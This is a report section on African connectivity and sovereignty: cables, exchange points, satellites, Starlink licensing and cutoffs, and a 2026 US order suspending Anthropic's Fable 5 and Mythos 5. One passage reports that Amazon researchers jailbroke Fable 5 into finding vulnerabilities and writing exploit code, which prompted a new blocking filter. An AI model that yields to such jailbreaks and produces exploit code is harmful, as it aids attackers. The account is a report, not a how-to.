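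Kenya had by then announced its own cable, TEAMS, which it built with Etisalat of the United Arab Emirates. An American power-plant developer was behind the early plans for SEACOM. EASSy went ahead with a compromise. Eleven smaller operators, most of them African, formed a company that put $20 million into the $248 million project and borrowed another $70.7 million from development banks, according to KICTANet's *An Update on the East African Submarine Cable System [EASSy]*. The company had to sell capacity to any licensed buyer on equal terms. The company's lawyers describe these duties in IJGlobal's *EASSy high-speed telecoms debut in Africa* as a safeguard against the "cartel-like structures" of earlier African cables.

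The quarrel helped delay EASSy from 2008 to 2010, but East Africa ended up with three competing cables instead of one. It is hard to tell how much the open-access rules lowered prices. South African prices fell by about 40% when SEACOM arrived, before EASSy opened, so much of the overall decline probably came from competition. The rules would have mattered more if EASSy had been the only cable. This suggests that African states don't always have to act together to get better terms, although few of them could have afforded to do what Kenya did.

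### Kenya's internet exchange point

Local messages still travelled abroad after cables became cheaper. Two internet providers in Nairobi can send each other traffic directly only if their networks are connected. An internet exchange point connects them through a shared switch, usually in a data centre, into which each provider plugs a line. Without this connection, both providers pay a foreign carrier, and an email to someone across the road may go through Europe or the United States.

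Kenyan internet providers opened an internet exchange point, KIXP, in late 2000. It reduced the need for the international links that Telkom Kenya, the state operator, sold to customers. Within a week, Telkom Kenya asked the regulator to close the exchange, according to AFRINIC's *IXP helped foster government industry cooperation in Kenya*. The regulator ordered it to shut down on 8 December, IFEX reported.

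*Fighting for What's Right* (Longwe, 2012) gives the providers' account, written by one of their executives. Opponents had called the exchange a threat to national security, but the providers persuaded security officials that Kenya was more at risk without it. They also argued that if a switch needed a licence, so did every office network in the country. They appealed to a tribunal but settled before the hearing by applying for a licence, which let the regulator save face. KIXP reopened on 14 February 2002 with three providers, according to AfNOG's *KIXP Online!*. Neither the settlement nor the reopening required the agreement of a foreign company or government.

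Kende reports that Kenya and Nigeria each exchanged about 30% of their internet traffic locally in 2012 and nearly 70% in 2020. Peak traffic grew from 1 to 19 gigabits per second through Kenya's exchange, KIXP, and from 0.3 to 125 through Nigeria's. Kende estimates that this saves $6 million a year in Kenya and $40 million in Nigeria. The Kenyan figure is roughly 20,000 Mb/s multiplied by the $25 a month that each would have cost on an international link. It may overstate the savings because it assumes that people would have used as much data from abroad, which is doubtful because local connections are faster and encourage use. But it also understates them by leaving out private connections between companies in the same data centre.

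Foreign companies drove much of the growth. Google, Facebook, Netflix and others installed caches in both countries. These machines store copies of popular videos and other files near the people who want them. One large company went from serving none of its traffic locally to 80% in a little over six months. However, most Kenyan and Nigerian websites remained on servers abroad because hosting there was cheaper. A high share of local traffic is therefore good for cost and speed, but it is little indication of who owns the content.

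The exchanges also made it easier for these companies to join. Both stopped requiring each member to exchange traffic with every other member, and Nigeria's no longer required a Nigerian licence. KIXP had 125 member networks in April 2026, according to the Internet Society's *Kenya Internet Exchange Point*, up from 25 in 2012.

### Fast internet and employment

The new cables probably brought benefits beyond lower bills. *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (Hjort and Poulsen, 2019) uses three sets of survey data from 12 countries. It compares people living within 500 metres of a country's main land-based cables with people a little farther away, before and after an undersea cable reached the coast. If employment in the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, any extra rise near the land-based cables is an effect of faster internet.

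Employment rose 3.1% to 13.2% more in connected places than in unconnected ones, depending on the survey. Most of the gain was in skilled jobs, although less educated workers also gained. The study found little sign that jobs had simply moved from one area to another. In some of the countries, more firms opened and existing ones exported more.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The economist David Roodman re-analysed the data in 2024 and found that most of the results depended on how the study placed respondents on the map or defined a connected area. The study also compares fast internet with slow internet, not African ownership with foreign ownership. But if the study is even roughly right, fewer people would have had jobs in a country whose government kept out foreign-backed cables until Africans could pay for their own.

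### Google's and Meta's cables and recent outages

Telecoms companies used to build most undersea cables, but some of the largest users now build their own. Google owns Equiano, which runs from Portugal down the west coast of Africa to South Africa. Meta leads the consortium behind 2Africa, a cable that encircles the continent, and the consortium also has African members. Consortia still carry out most cable projects, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and their members are typically companies that want to use the cable.

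These cables add capacity, but the companies that own them also run some of the services that use them most. Google could in principle favour its own services on Equiano. An African government can attach conditions to the landing licence, and the operators that buy capacity can threaten to use another cable, but neither option helps much in a country with only one good connection.

Outages have so far done more visible damage than cable owners have. In March 2024, four cables, including SAT-3, were severed near Côte d'Ivoire, probably by an undersea landslide. For days, people in Nigeria, Ghana and other West African countries had only intermittent internet. The break disrupted online banking and Ghana's stock exchange, according to Semafor's *East Africa outages stir fears over Africa's internet vulnerabilities*. Microsoft reported that the break also reduced capacity for its cloud customers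 in South Africa. Equiano, a cable owned by one American company, escaped damage and took over some of the traffic, which made the region less vulnerable.

In May 2024 the EASSy and SEACOM undersea cables both broke. They had competed on price since 2010, but both run down Africa's east coast, and competition between owners does not guarantee that their cables will fail at different times. A buyer that wants protection from outages has to consider the cables' routes as well as their ownership.

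Politics can also turn an accident into a long outage. In February 2024, the anchor of a ship attacked by Yemen's Houthi rebels probably damaged three cables in the Red Sea. They were still out of service in May because of tensions over access to the waters. Red Sea cables broke again in September 2025, and Microsoft warned Azure cloud customers to expect delays on traffic through the Middle East. It rerouted the traffic, so most of those customers had slower service rather than losing it entirely.

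### How far the comparison with AI goes

The lesson about domestic monopolies applies to AI almost unchanged. If a government built a national data centre and required every ministry, and perhaps every bank, to use it, the company running it would be in much the same position as Angola Telecom was with SAT-3. It could charge high prices and blame the cost of foreign chips, and its customers could not leave. NEPAD's open-access rule and a right for customers to go elsewhere would be sensible conditions for any data centre built with public money, and a regulator could enforce both under domestic law.

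Competition should also lower the price of AI, but it offers less protection against losing a model than against losing a cable. If TEAMS fails, the Kenyan nurse's question can travel over another cable and the answer will be the same. If a supplier withdraws the hosted model behind the nurse's app, the developer can connect to another within hours, but the new model may give different advice about a dose, so someone has to test it on Kenyan treatment guidelines and in the languages patients speak before a clinic can rely on it.

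African governments also have less power over the supplier of a hosted model than over a cable operator. A cable has to come ashore, and the state can license the landing station, set its prices or order it to admit competitors. Mauritius used such powers to get a better price than South Africa on the same cable. A model hosted in Virginia gives the Mauritian government no comparable facility to regulate. The government could block access to the model, but that would hurt local users at least as much as the supplier.

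The SAT-3 undersea cable had 36 investors from 35 countries, so no single home government had authority over all of them. A hosted AI model usually has one owner and one home government, so an app would have to work acceptably with models from several countries to get similar protection from control by a single government.

Caches brought foreign content into Kenya without Kenya having to own it. They work because thousands of people want the same video, whereas each nurse's question is different and a model has to compute a new answer every time. To compute those answers in Nairobi, someone has to install the model there, with enough GPUs to run it, and the supplier has to allow it.

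## Satellites from Intelsat to Starlink

A satellite link needs only a dish, so unlike a cable, it has no landing station that an African regulator could license or close. The satellite itself is beyond any regulator's reach. African states have tried to gain control over satellite links by changing international rules, buying satellites, and licensing foreign operators. Licensing has given them the most practical power, but it mainly lets them stop a service and does not let them keep one running.

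### Votes in Intelsat

Until recently, most communications satellites used the geostationary orbit, 35,786 km above the equator. A satellite there takes a day to circle the Earth, so it stays above the same spot and a fixed dish can point at it.

The United States and its partners founded Intelsat in 1964, and its satellites carried most intercontinental calls and broadcasts in the following decades. Members voted in proportion to their investment. The American member, the company Comsat, started with 61% and managed the system. The founding table of shares listed 19 countries, none of them African. Countries that joined later could hold at most 17% in total, and the founders' shares shrank proportionally as they joined, so the American share could not fall below 50.6% (83% of 61%). A seat on the governing committee required 1.5%, which small members could reach only by combining their shares.

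New agreements in 1973 capped any member's vote at 40% and tied investment to use. They also let five or more members from one region share a seat on the board however little they had invested, which gave African members representation but few votes. The requirement that Intelsat charge every customer the same rate for the same type of service was probably worth more to them, because a country with little traffic paid no more per circuit than the United States did. The owners of the SAT-3 cable later did not promise equal rates. In 1975 Algeria became the first country to lease Intelsat capacity for its domestic network, which let it connect towns in the Sahara without buying a satellite.

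African members could not preserve this arrangement. In 2000 the US Congress passed a law that threatened to restrict Intelsat's access to the American market unless it became a private company, which it did in 2001. A small intergovernmental body still monitors whether Intelsat serves poor countries, but the company has belonged to SES of Luxembourg since July 2025.

### The Bogotá Declaration and reserved positions

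The geostationary orbit is a ring with limited room, because satellites that use the same frequencies interfere with each other if they are too close together. In the 1970s the ITU registered positions mostly in the order countries asked for them. Countries without satellites feared the good positions would be gone by the time they could afford a satellite.

Congo, Kenya, Uganda and Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) joined Colombia, Ecuador and Indonesia in signing the Bogotá Declaration in December 1976. They claimed that the stretch of orbit above each equatorial country was part of its territory, and that anyone who wanted to keep a satellite there needed its permission. They argued that the orbit exists only because of the Earth's gravity, so it is a natural resource of the countries below and does not belong to outer space.

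The argument was weak in physics and in law. The gravity of the whole Earth holds a satellite in place, and Kenya contributes no more to it than a country of the same mass elsewhere. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which Uganda had joined, forbids states to claim sovereignty over outer space. The signatories replied that nobody had defined where space begins, but hardly anyone accepted that it begins above 35,786 km. The four African signatories also could not enforce the claim, since none of them could launch a satellite or remove one.

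Developing countries had more success with a more modest demand. At ITU conferences in 1985 and 1988, they won a plan that reserved at least one geostationary position for every member, with 800 megahertz of radio spectrum to serve its own territory, no matter how late the country was ready to use them.

The plan had limited practical value for most African countries because few had enough traffic to fill a satellite. The reserved frequencies were also outside the most popular ranges, which had cheaper equipment and stayed open to whoever applied first. Positions in the television version of the plan degraded as other countries registered satellites nearby. In 2019 the ITU let countries with badly degraded positions, many of them African, apply for new ones ahead of everyone else.

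The plan also covers only the geostationary orbit. Companies such as SpaceX, the American owner of Starlink, run constellations of low-orbit satellites that pass over every country, and they still register frequencies through a government on a first-come basis. In February 2026 Congo, one of the Bogotá signatories, submitted a paper to the ITU, *Satellite constellations and the future of connectivity in Central Africa* (2026), on the economic, regulatory and sovereignty challenges of these constellations. States can, however, use their ordinary territorial sovereignty to refuse permission for dishes on their territory to transmit, and this power has mattered far more than claims to orbit.

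### RASCOM, NigComSat and AngoSat

Some African governments bought satellites. By the early 1990s, forty-five countries had set up an organisation called RASCOM to carry calls between African countries without European transit fees and to reach rural areas. Nigeria and Angola wanted national satellites for telephone, internet and broadcasting, and hoped to sell spare capacity to their neighbours. All three projects had problems soon after launch.

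| | RASCOM-QAF1 | NigComSat-1 | AngoSat-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Thales Alenia Space, a French-Italian company | China Academy of Space Technology | Energia of Russia, with communications equipment from Airbus |
| Launch | December 2007, on a European rocket | May 2007, on a Chinese rocket | December 2017, on a Ukrainian-built rocket |
| Reported cost | About $400 million | About $300 million | About $320 million |
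| Failure | A helium leak cut its expected life from 15 years to about two | Lost power in November 2008 | Lost contact soon after launch; declared lost in April 2018 |
| Replacement | August 2010, same builder | December 2011, same builder | October 2022, a different Russian builder |

The costs are approximate and don't all cover the same items. The RASCOM figure is the least reliable, because it appears mainly in political writing about Muammar Gaddafi, whose government was the project's largest backer.

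Insurance or the original contract covered much of the cost of replacing the failed satellites, but Nigeria was without its satellite for three years and Angola for nearly five. Russia gave Angola capacity on other satellites in the meantime. A customer that had leased capacity from an operator with a large fleet could have expected to move to another satellite much sooner.

Nigeria can command its replacement satellite, NigComSat-1R, from Abuja and decide who uses it, and China cannot withdraw it by cancelling a subscription. But Nigeria depended on China for the design, the launch, much of the training and a large loan. It will need a foreign builder again when the satellite wears out, and NigComSat-1R was designed to last 15 years, until the end of 2026. As with GPUs, the supplier has more power over the next purchase than over equipment already in use.

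Idle capacity was another risk. NigComSat-1 had 28 transponders, the units that receive a signal and send it back to Earth. A $300 million satellite that lasts 15 years costs $20 million a year before interest and running costs. At an illustrative rent of $1.5 million a year per transponder, the owner has to keep 14 of them rented for all 15 years to recover the purchase price.

These three projects are not a fair sample of African satellites. Egypt's first Nilesat, built by a European company and launched in 1998, broadcast television for about 15 years and had a large Arabic-speaking audience to pay for it. Owning a satellite can work where there are enough customers. For internet access, however, satellites like these now compete with networks such as Starlink.

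### How Starlink reached Africa

A question sent through a geostationary satellite and its answer travel about 143,000 km in total, which takes nearly half a second. Starlink's satellites fly at roughly 550 km, so the delay is much shorter. But each one passes out of view within minutes, so continuous service requires thousands of them. SpaceX had launched 10,790 by the end of 2025, according to African Business' *Amazon and Starlink bring satellite battle to Africa* (2026). Wellington Muzengeza, a political risk analyst quoted in WardheerNews' *Starlink's expansion across 30 African countries sparks debate over digital sovereignty* (2026), has yet to see an African initiative that could compete directly with Starlink.

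Starlink opened in Nigeria in 2023 and covered 30 African markets by November 2026, with launches expected in 15 more. It still has few customers. Space in Africa's *Starlink Expands to 26 African Markets* puts the number at about 300,000 in June 2026, 64% of them in Nigeria, Zimbabwe and Zambia. African Business estimates 500,000 users. The two figures may be compatible, since several people can share one subscription.

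Starlink had 22,282 subscribers in Kenya in December 2025 and ranked eighth among internet providers, according to TechCabal's *Who Owns Africa's Sky?* Its market share was 0.9%. Most Kenyans would not notice if it shut down, although a remote clinic that relied on it might lose its only good connection. A shutdown would do more harm in Zimbabwe, where Starlink has 67,057 subscriptions and is growing rapidly. Price also limits the number of customers. In a January 2025 survey of 12 African markets, Starlink was cheaper than the leading internet providers in only five.

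Satellites may soon reach many more people through ordinary phones. allAfrica's *Airtel Africa Is First Operator in Africa to Commercially Launch Starlink* (2026) reports that Airtel Africa and Starlink launched a service in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2026 that handles text messages and light apps such as WhatsApp on compatible smartphones. The regulator can therefore deal with a licensed operator that has masts and staff in the country, although SpaceX still runs the satellites.

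### American pressure to grant licences

US diplomats have helped Starlink get licences. ProPublica reported in May 2025 that the American ambassador to Gambia had pressed the communications minister to approve the company. When they met, she raised American-funded projects, including a $25 million programme to improve the electricity system, and then turned to Starlink. A senior Gambian official told ProPublica that she seemed to be connecting the two. Gambia had still not approved Starlink when the article appeared. The State Department defended its support for Starlink as promoting an American company.

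The Washington Post reported the same month on State Department messages about countries that faced new American tariffs. Lesotho, which sells a lot of clothing to the United States and had been threatened with a 50% tariff, licensed Starlink in April 2025. According to an internal American memo, Lesotho's government hoped the licence would show goodwill in the trade talks. The messages the Post described did not show American officials offering lower tariffs in exchange for a licence, but Lesotho could have worked out without an explicit offer that granting one might please the United States.

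In both cases the United States wanted a licence and used aid and trade as leverage to get it, and nobody threatened to turn off a satellite. African governments may therefore face pressure over AI suppliers even if those suppliers never threaten to withdraw.

Pressure does not explain most of Starlink's growth. According to TeleGeography's *Starlink Expanding in Africa*, Starlink had launched in eight African countries by the end of 2023 and doubled that number in 2024, so more than half of its 30 current markets opened before the second Trump administration took office. Diplomacy and demand can also be hard to separate. Telecompaper's *Cote d'Ivoire approves Starlink launch, Cybastion data centre at US diplomatic visit* reports that in July 2026 a visiting American official announced that Côte d'Ivoire had approved Starlink, but the announcement is not evidence that he had to press for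 it.

### Governments that said no

South Africa has so far resisted. Its law requires companies with individual telecoms licences to be at least 30% owned by groups disadvantaged under apartheid. SpaceX has refused to give up 30% of its local operation, according to *'Loyal to your old country'* (Stanciuc, 2026). *No Starlink licence application in SA yet* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that the company had not applied for a licence by June 2026.

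In December 2025 the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, tried to get around the dispute by directing the regulator, ICASA, to consider "equity equivalents", under which a foreign company invests in things such as training or local suppliers instead of selling shares. ICASA replied in May 2026 that Parliament would have to change the law first. The amendment bill now proposed would not make Starlink's entry easier, according to *Starlink still no closer to SA market access* (Schutters, 2026). On 9 November the business group Sakeliga asked the High Court to set ICASA's decision aside, and the regulator will oppose the case, according to *Icasa to fight Sakeliga's court bid over 30% ownership rule* (TechCentral, 2026).

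Winning that case might not be enough to get Starlink a licence. ICASA maintains that it cannot issue new network licences without a ministerial direction, which it has sought since 2016 (Mawson, 2026, *A decade on, ICASA edges towards new network licences*). Amazon, which is building a rival constellation, avoided much of this problem by working with Herotel, a South African internet provider.

A 30% stake in Starlink's South African company would bring its owners income but no control over the satellites or the software. Muzengeza makes this point about local shareholdings in general. South Africa's rule could still serve its purpose of sharing wealth after apartheid, but the lack of control is a reason to doubt that it would protect the country from a cutoff. Anshu Vij of Hughes, another satellite company, told Tredger (2026), in *Satellite sovereignty demands operator compliance*, that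 India wants its own constellation, "not a constellation that can be switched off". That would be a more direct safeguard, but few African states could afford it.

Namibia refused Starlink a licence in March 2026. The regulator found that the company met its technical, financial and competition requirements but failed on national security, compliance record and ownership, according to Space in Africa's *Namibia's Communications Regulator Confirms Dismissal of Starlink's Licence Appeals* (2026). The law requires 51% Namibian ownership, and the Government Gazette (2026) listed Starlink's as 0%. The regulator had issued an order in November 2024 for Starlink to stop operating, and had confiscated dishes. Over 98% of the comments in a public consultation supported the company.

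A court can also suspend a licence already granted, which limits the power of both the company and the ministry that issued it. Senegal's ministry authorised Starlink, an American service, in November 2025, and it opened in February 2026. Sonatel, the country's largest operator, which is partly French-owned, challenged the authorisation in court. Telecompaper's *Sonatel obtains court suspension of Starlink services in legal licensing appeal* describes its argument that Starlink had escaped the heavy obligations and fees that other operators bear. The Supreme Court suspended the authorisation in September and kept it suspended on 4 November, according to The Rio Times' *Senegal Court Keeps Starlink Licence Frozen* (2026).

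After months of talks with SpaceX about matters including fees and tax, Equatorial Guinea put Starlink's marketing and financial transactions under the supervision of its telecoms regulator, according to Telecompaper's *Equatorial Guinea places Starlink sales under regulatory supervision*.

These governments all had some hold over a company much richer than they are. SpaceX needs permission to use radio spectrum and to import and sell dishes, and customers have to be able to pay. But refusing the company also deprives people of its service. Malatsi told a conference that satellite services could benefit between eight and 12 million people in sub-Saharan Africa if growth is high, but fewer than 1.5 million if it is low, and that much of the difference depends on regulation and the price of dishes (Mawson, 2026, *Malatsi backs LEO operators as ICASA calls the shots*). He favours letting more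 operators in, so the higher number suits his argument.

### Uganda's election shutdown

African governments can also get a foreign operator to cut off service to their own citizens. Two days before Uganda's general election on 15 January 2026, the Uganda Communications Commission ordered operators to suspend public internet access. Satellite internet might have let people avoid the shutdown, but SpaceX had already disabled Starlink terminals there at the regulator's request, including ones that customers had imported from elsewhere.

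Starlink had no licence in Uganda that the regulator could threaten to revoke, but the regulator could offer the prospect of one. Ugandan authorities had also begun to require military clearance for imported dishes. SpaceX, for its part, had an interest in showing other African regulators that it followed orders.

Starlink continued to operate in Iran, where SpaceX had no such prospects, despite the government's complaint to the ITU. The ITU's regulations board found that Starlink was operating there without permission. It asked the United States and Norway, which had registered the satellites, to help stop the service. During an Iranian shutdown in January 2026, activists reported that SpaceX had waived its fees. A state's legal right to refuse a satellite service is therefore most useful when the operator wants something from that state, or when the operator's home government is willing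 to enforce that right.

Local assets also give a state leverage over a foreign operator. In 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's Brazilian bank accounts over fines owed by X, the social network that Elon Musk also controls. Starlink at first refused an order to block X, but complied within days.

The digital rights group Access Now counted 21 internet shutdowns in 15 African countries in 2024, but there is no well-documented case of SpaceX cutting off a licensed African country for political reasons. So far, a Ugandan clinic that relies on a hosted AI model has had more reason to fear being cut off by its own government than by SpaceX. This record is weak evidence about the future, because Starlink has operated in Africa for less than four years and few African governments have quarrelled seriously with Washington over it.

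### Starlink in the wars in Sudan and Ukraine

Fighting between Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, has badly damaged the country's telephone networks since April 2023. People brought in Starlink dishes without a licence. Aid workers and civilians depend on them, but the warring parties also use them and profit from selling access, according to research by the Tahrir Institute for Middle East Policy and SMEX cited by WardheerNews.

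In April 2024 Starlink warned customers that it would end service in countries where it had no licence, including Sudan, from the end of the month. In May, 94 humanitarian and human rights organisations objected that a disruption would disproportionately harm civilians and aid workers. Dishes in Sudan kept working, at least widely enough to remain vital to communications in late 2026. Neither the threat nor the apparent failure to carry it out depended on a Sudanese regulator, so in practice SpaceX made a decision about wartime communications that a functioning state would normally have made.

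The war in Ukraine provides evidence that a satellite network's owner can cut service during a battle. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered an engineer to cut coverage in parts of Ukraine in late September 2022, including around Kherson, as Ukrainian forces were retaking territory. According to its sources, staff deactivated at least 100 terminals, and Ukrainian troops lost contact with drones and had trouble aiming artillery. SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate, and Musk had said some months before the report that he would never turn off Ukraine's terminals. The account rests largely on unnamed sources, so the order remains disputed. SpaceX's technical ability to cut coverage is less doubtful, since it disabled terminals across Uganda.

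The ability to cut off service can also be used as a threat. In February 2025, Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting Ukraine's access to Starlink during talks about the country's minerals. Musk denied this too. If the report is right, it is close to what advocates of African ownership fear, which is that a private company's home government will use the company's service to win an unrelated concession.

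SpaceX can block individual users as well as whole regions. In February 2026, it and the Ukrainian government introduced a list of approved terminals and blocked others, which disrupted Russian units that had been using smuggled ones. The same method would be hard to use in Sudan because someone would have to decide whom to approve, and each side could try to exclude aid groups and civilians in areas the other controls.

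A licence could require SpaceX to give notice before it ends a service, and a regulator could fine it for failing to do so, but a regulator in Nairobi could not restore the service. A second connection, preferably one that doesn't depend on SpaceX, offers more practical protection. A clinic could use a satellite connection when cables break and a mobile network when Starlink fails. In July 2025, a software fault took Starlink down worldwide for about two and a half hours. Eutelsat OneWeb, a European rival, already serves businesses and telecoms operators in South Africa, Namibia, Angola, Ghana and Gabon.

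The supplier of a hosted AI model can similarly cut off service, but it needs neither a dish in the country nor a spectrum licence. A regulator that wants to influence the supplier therefore has to find some other permission, payment or customer that the company wants to keep.

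## When AI models and cloud services have been cut off

Companies have offered hosted AI models to the general public only since late 2022, so there have been few cutoffs. The largest came in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreigners access to its two newest models. Older cutoffs of email, office software and cloud storage also provide some evidence, because a supplier can switch those services off in much the same way.

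### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that use it to find and fix software flaws.

On Friday, 12 June, at 5:21 pm in Washington and just after midnight in Nairobi, Anthropic received an export-control directive. The directive required the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the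 Commerce Department had sent the directive.

The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the order was also a reversal, since President Trump had told the same department a year earlier to promote American AI abroad.

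The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets a model past its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including older and weaker ones and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. If so, the order did little to keep this ability from foreigners. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders cannot easily weigh the two accounts. Hiru News' *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reports that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, defended putting national security ahead of a company's revenue and valuation.

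Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the administration had also asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Anthropic may therefore have had some warning, although its customers had none.

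On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", while Fable 5 stayed off. According to Bove, these partners were over 100 companies and federal agencies, all based in the United States. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days offline. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait for Anthropic to restore it there.

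Anthropic also made concessions, though TechCentral's *Washington backs down on Anthropic AI export curbs* (2026) presents the outcome as a retreat by the government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate with it on protocols for these and future models. The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

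The version of Fable 5 that customers got back also had a new filter from Anthropic. In over 99% of cases it blocks the technique Amazon found, but it also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Fable 5 passes these to an older model, Opus 4.8. Software companies in Lagos had no say in the change, even if it made the tool less useful to them.

### What Africans lost in June

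The best-documented African loss is small. In the blog post *America Switched Off My AI* (2026), a software developer in Cape Town describes finding on 13 June that Fable 5 had disappeared from the list of available models. That week the developer had used it to trace an error in purchase-order data from the original reports to the figures on a dashboard, which an older Claude model had struggled to do. Opus 4.8 was still available and nearly completed the test the developer had planned for Fable 5.

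The developer's own software could in principle send requests to several suppliers, but the alternatives were not ready. Even a finished version of the software could not have made another model as good as Fable 5. The post describes this limit as "technical portability, not capability portability".

Larger losses are unlikely because the models were only three days old. Yasmine Abdillahi, writing for the Atlantic Council, says few institutions depended on them yet. Rwandan teachers with Claude licences, for example, would have lost the newest model but kept the others. But Greenberg Traurig warns that a tool that automatically moves to a supplier's latest model could have stopped working. The Gemini app in Sierra Leone changed models this way during the school trial. A ministry can avoid the problem by having its developer specify a fixed version and name a fallback, though suppliers eventually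 retire old versions.

African commentators were more concerned about the precedent. Toluwani Akinniyi, a cybersecurity consultant quoted in the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay, said that many governments think they have acquired AI when they have only "temporary permission" to use another country's infrastructure. The morning after the order, Mohamet (2026) wrote in *Fable 5 et Mythos 5*, on a Senegalese news site, that access to some AI could now depend on nationality.

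Both are right about what the US government can do. The order is weaker evidence that the government wants to pressure Africa, since it applied equally to Kenyans, Germans and Canadians. This is only partly reassuring for African governments. Rwanda had signed an agreement with Anthropic four months earlier and had no quarrel with Washington over AI, but its citizens lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else.

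### Staged access to the newest models

A government can also delay foreigners' access to a new model, which causes less disruption than withdrawing it after release. In late June, at the US government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to partners that the government had approved. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned a wider release in the following weeks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not "optimal".

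An executive order of 2 June had already set up a voluntary review in which developers can offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. After the suspension, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to such models so that they can test the models and their safeguards. This might make another sudden withdrawal less likely, but it would not rule one out. The Commerce Department acted three days after Fable 5's launch, even though Anthropic had worked with the US government for weeks beforehand to test the model's safeguards.

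Waiting another month for a model matters little to a clinic or a school. Who gets access first matters more with a model like Mythos 5, which finds security flaws, because a bank that has it can fix its own software before criminals get a similar tool. African banks benefit when Microsoft or Cisco uses the model to fix products that those banks also use, but nobody does the same for software that a bank in Accra has written itself.

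It is unclear whether any African institution has had access to Mythos. In early June, about 200 organisations had access through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders. Wingrove and Metz name five, all American, so the rest could include an African bank or telecoms company. The organisations that regained access on 26 June were American, according to Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026). Four days later, Anthropic was still talking to the government about its other partners, including foreign ones.

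Abdillahi fears that repeated orders of this kind could lead to two tiers, with full capability for Americans and a weaker version for everyone else. In June, the lack of nationality checks worked against this because American customers lost Fable 5 too. They therefore had a reason to want it back quickly, much as American companies had a reason to oppose the encryption controls of the 1990s. Greenberg Traurig already advises companies to find out which of their users are foreign nationals. If suppliers can do the same, the next order could leave Americans connected, and there would be less pressure in the United States to lift it.

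### Which African countries AI companies exclude

Anthropic did not offer Claude in some African countries, so people there could not have lost access to it in June. The three largest American suppliers publish lists of where they provide their services and exclude everyone elsewhere.

In June 2026, OpenAI offered its API in all 54 African member states of the United Nations. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* also included all 54, as did Google's list for the Gemini API. In April, Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* left out nine:

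- Central African Republic
- Democratic Republic of the Congo
- Eritrea
- Ethiopia
- Libya
- Mali
- Somalia
- South Sudan
- Sudan.

Ethiopia has since gained access, according to Addis Insight's *Claude AI Expands Access to Ethiopia* (1 May 2026). The Democratic Republic of the Congo followed in September. Together they have nearly 250 million people, about twice as many as the other seven countries combined. Those seven are still excluded unless Anthropic has made further changes.

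Anthropic has said in general terms that it restricts regions because of legal, regulatory and security risks. US law probably doesn't require it to exclude Mali or Sudan entirely, since OpenAI and Google are also American and serve both. It seems more likely that Anthropic judged these markets too small to justify the work of checking who its customers are.

A government may be able to change that judgement by asking. *The Quiet Competence of Being "Late" to the AI Party* (Mbaya, 2026) reports that the Congolese digital ministry announced Claude's arrival after what it called official outreach to Anthropic. Neither side explained what the ministry had asked for or what had changed, so Anthropic might have been planning the move anyway.

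Before that, Congolese users got around the block with VPNs, which make a connection appear to come from another country. This is unreliable for a business. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that even paying with a card from an unsupported country will get a customer blocked.

Anthropic also restricts access based on who owns a company. In September 2025 it barred companies controlled by owners in unsupported regions such as China, wherever the companies operate, according to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). The Decoder reports that the rule applies to majority ownership and took effect immediately. A Chinese-owned mining company in Zambia would therefore be ineligible even though Zambia is on the list of supported countries. An updated policy took effect on 12 November 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic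 Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* describes it as excluding companies abroad if someone in any unsupported area controls them. Under that wording, a company in Senegal with a controlling owner in Mali could lose access to Claude without any action by either government.

Suppliers sometimes cut off customers for purely commercial reasons too. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped Claude subscriptions from working with OpenClaw, a popular program for running AI agents. According to AI in Arabia's *Anthropic Pulls the Plug on OpenClaw* (2026), Anthropic told developers on a Friday evening that the change would take effect the next afternoon, and the decision stranded developers in the Middle East and North Africa.

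### Earlier cutoffs of software and cloud services

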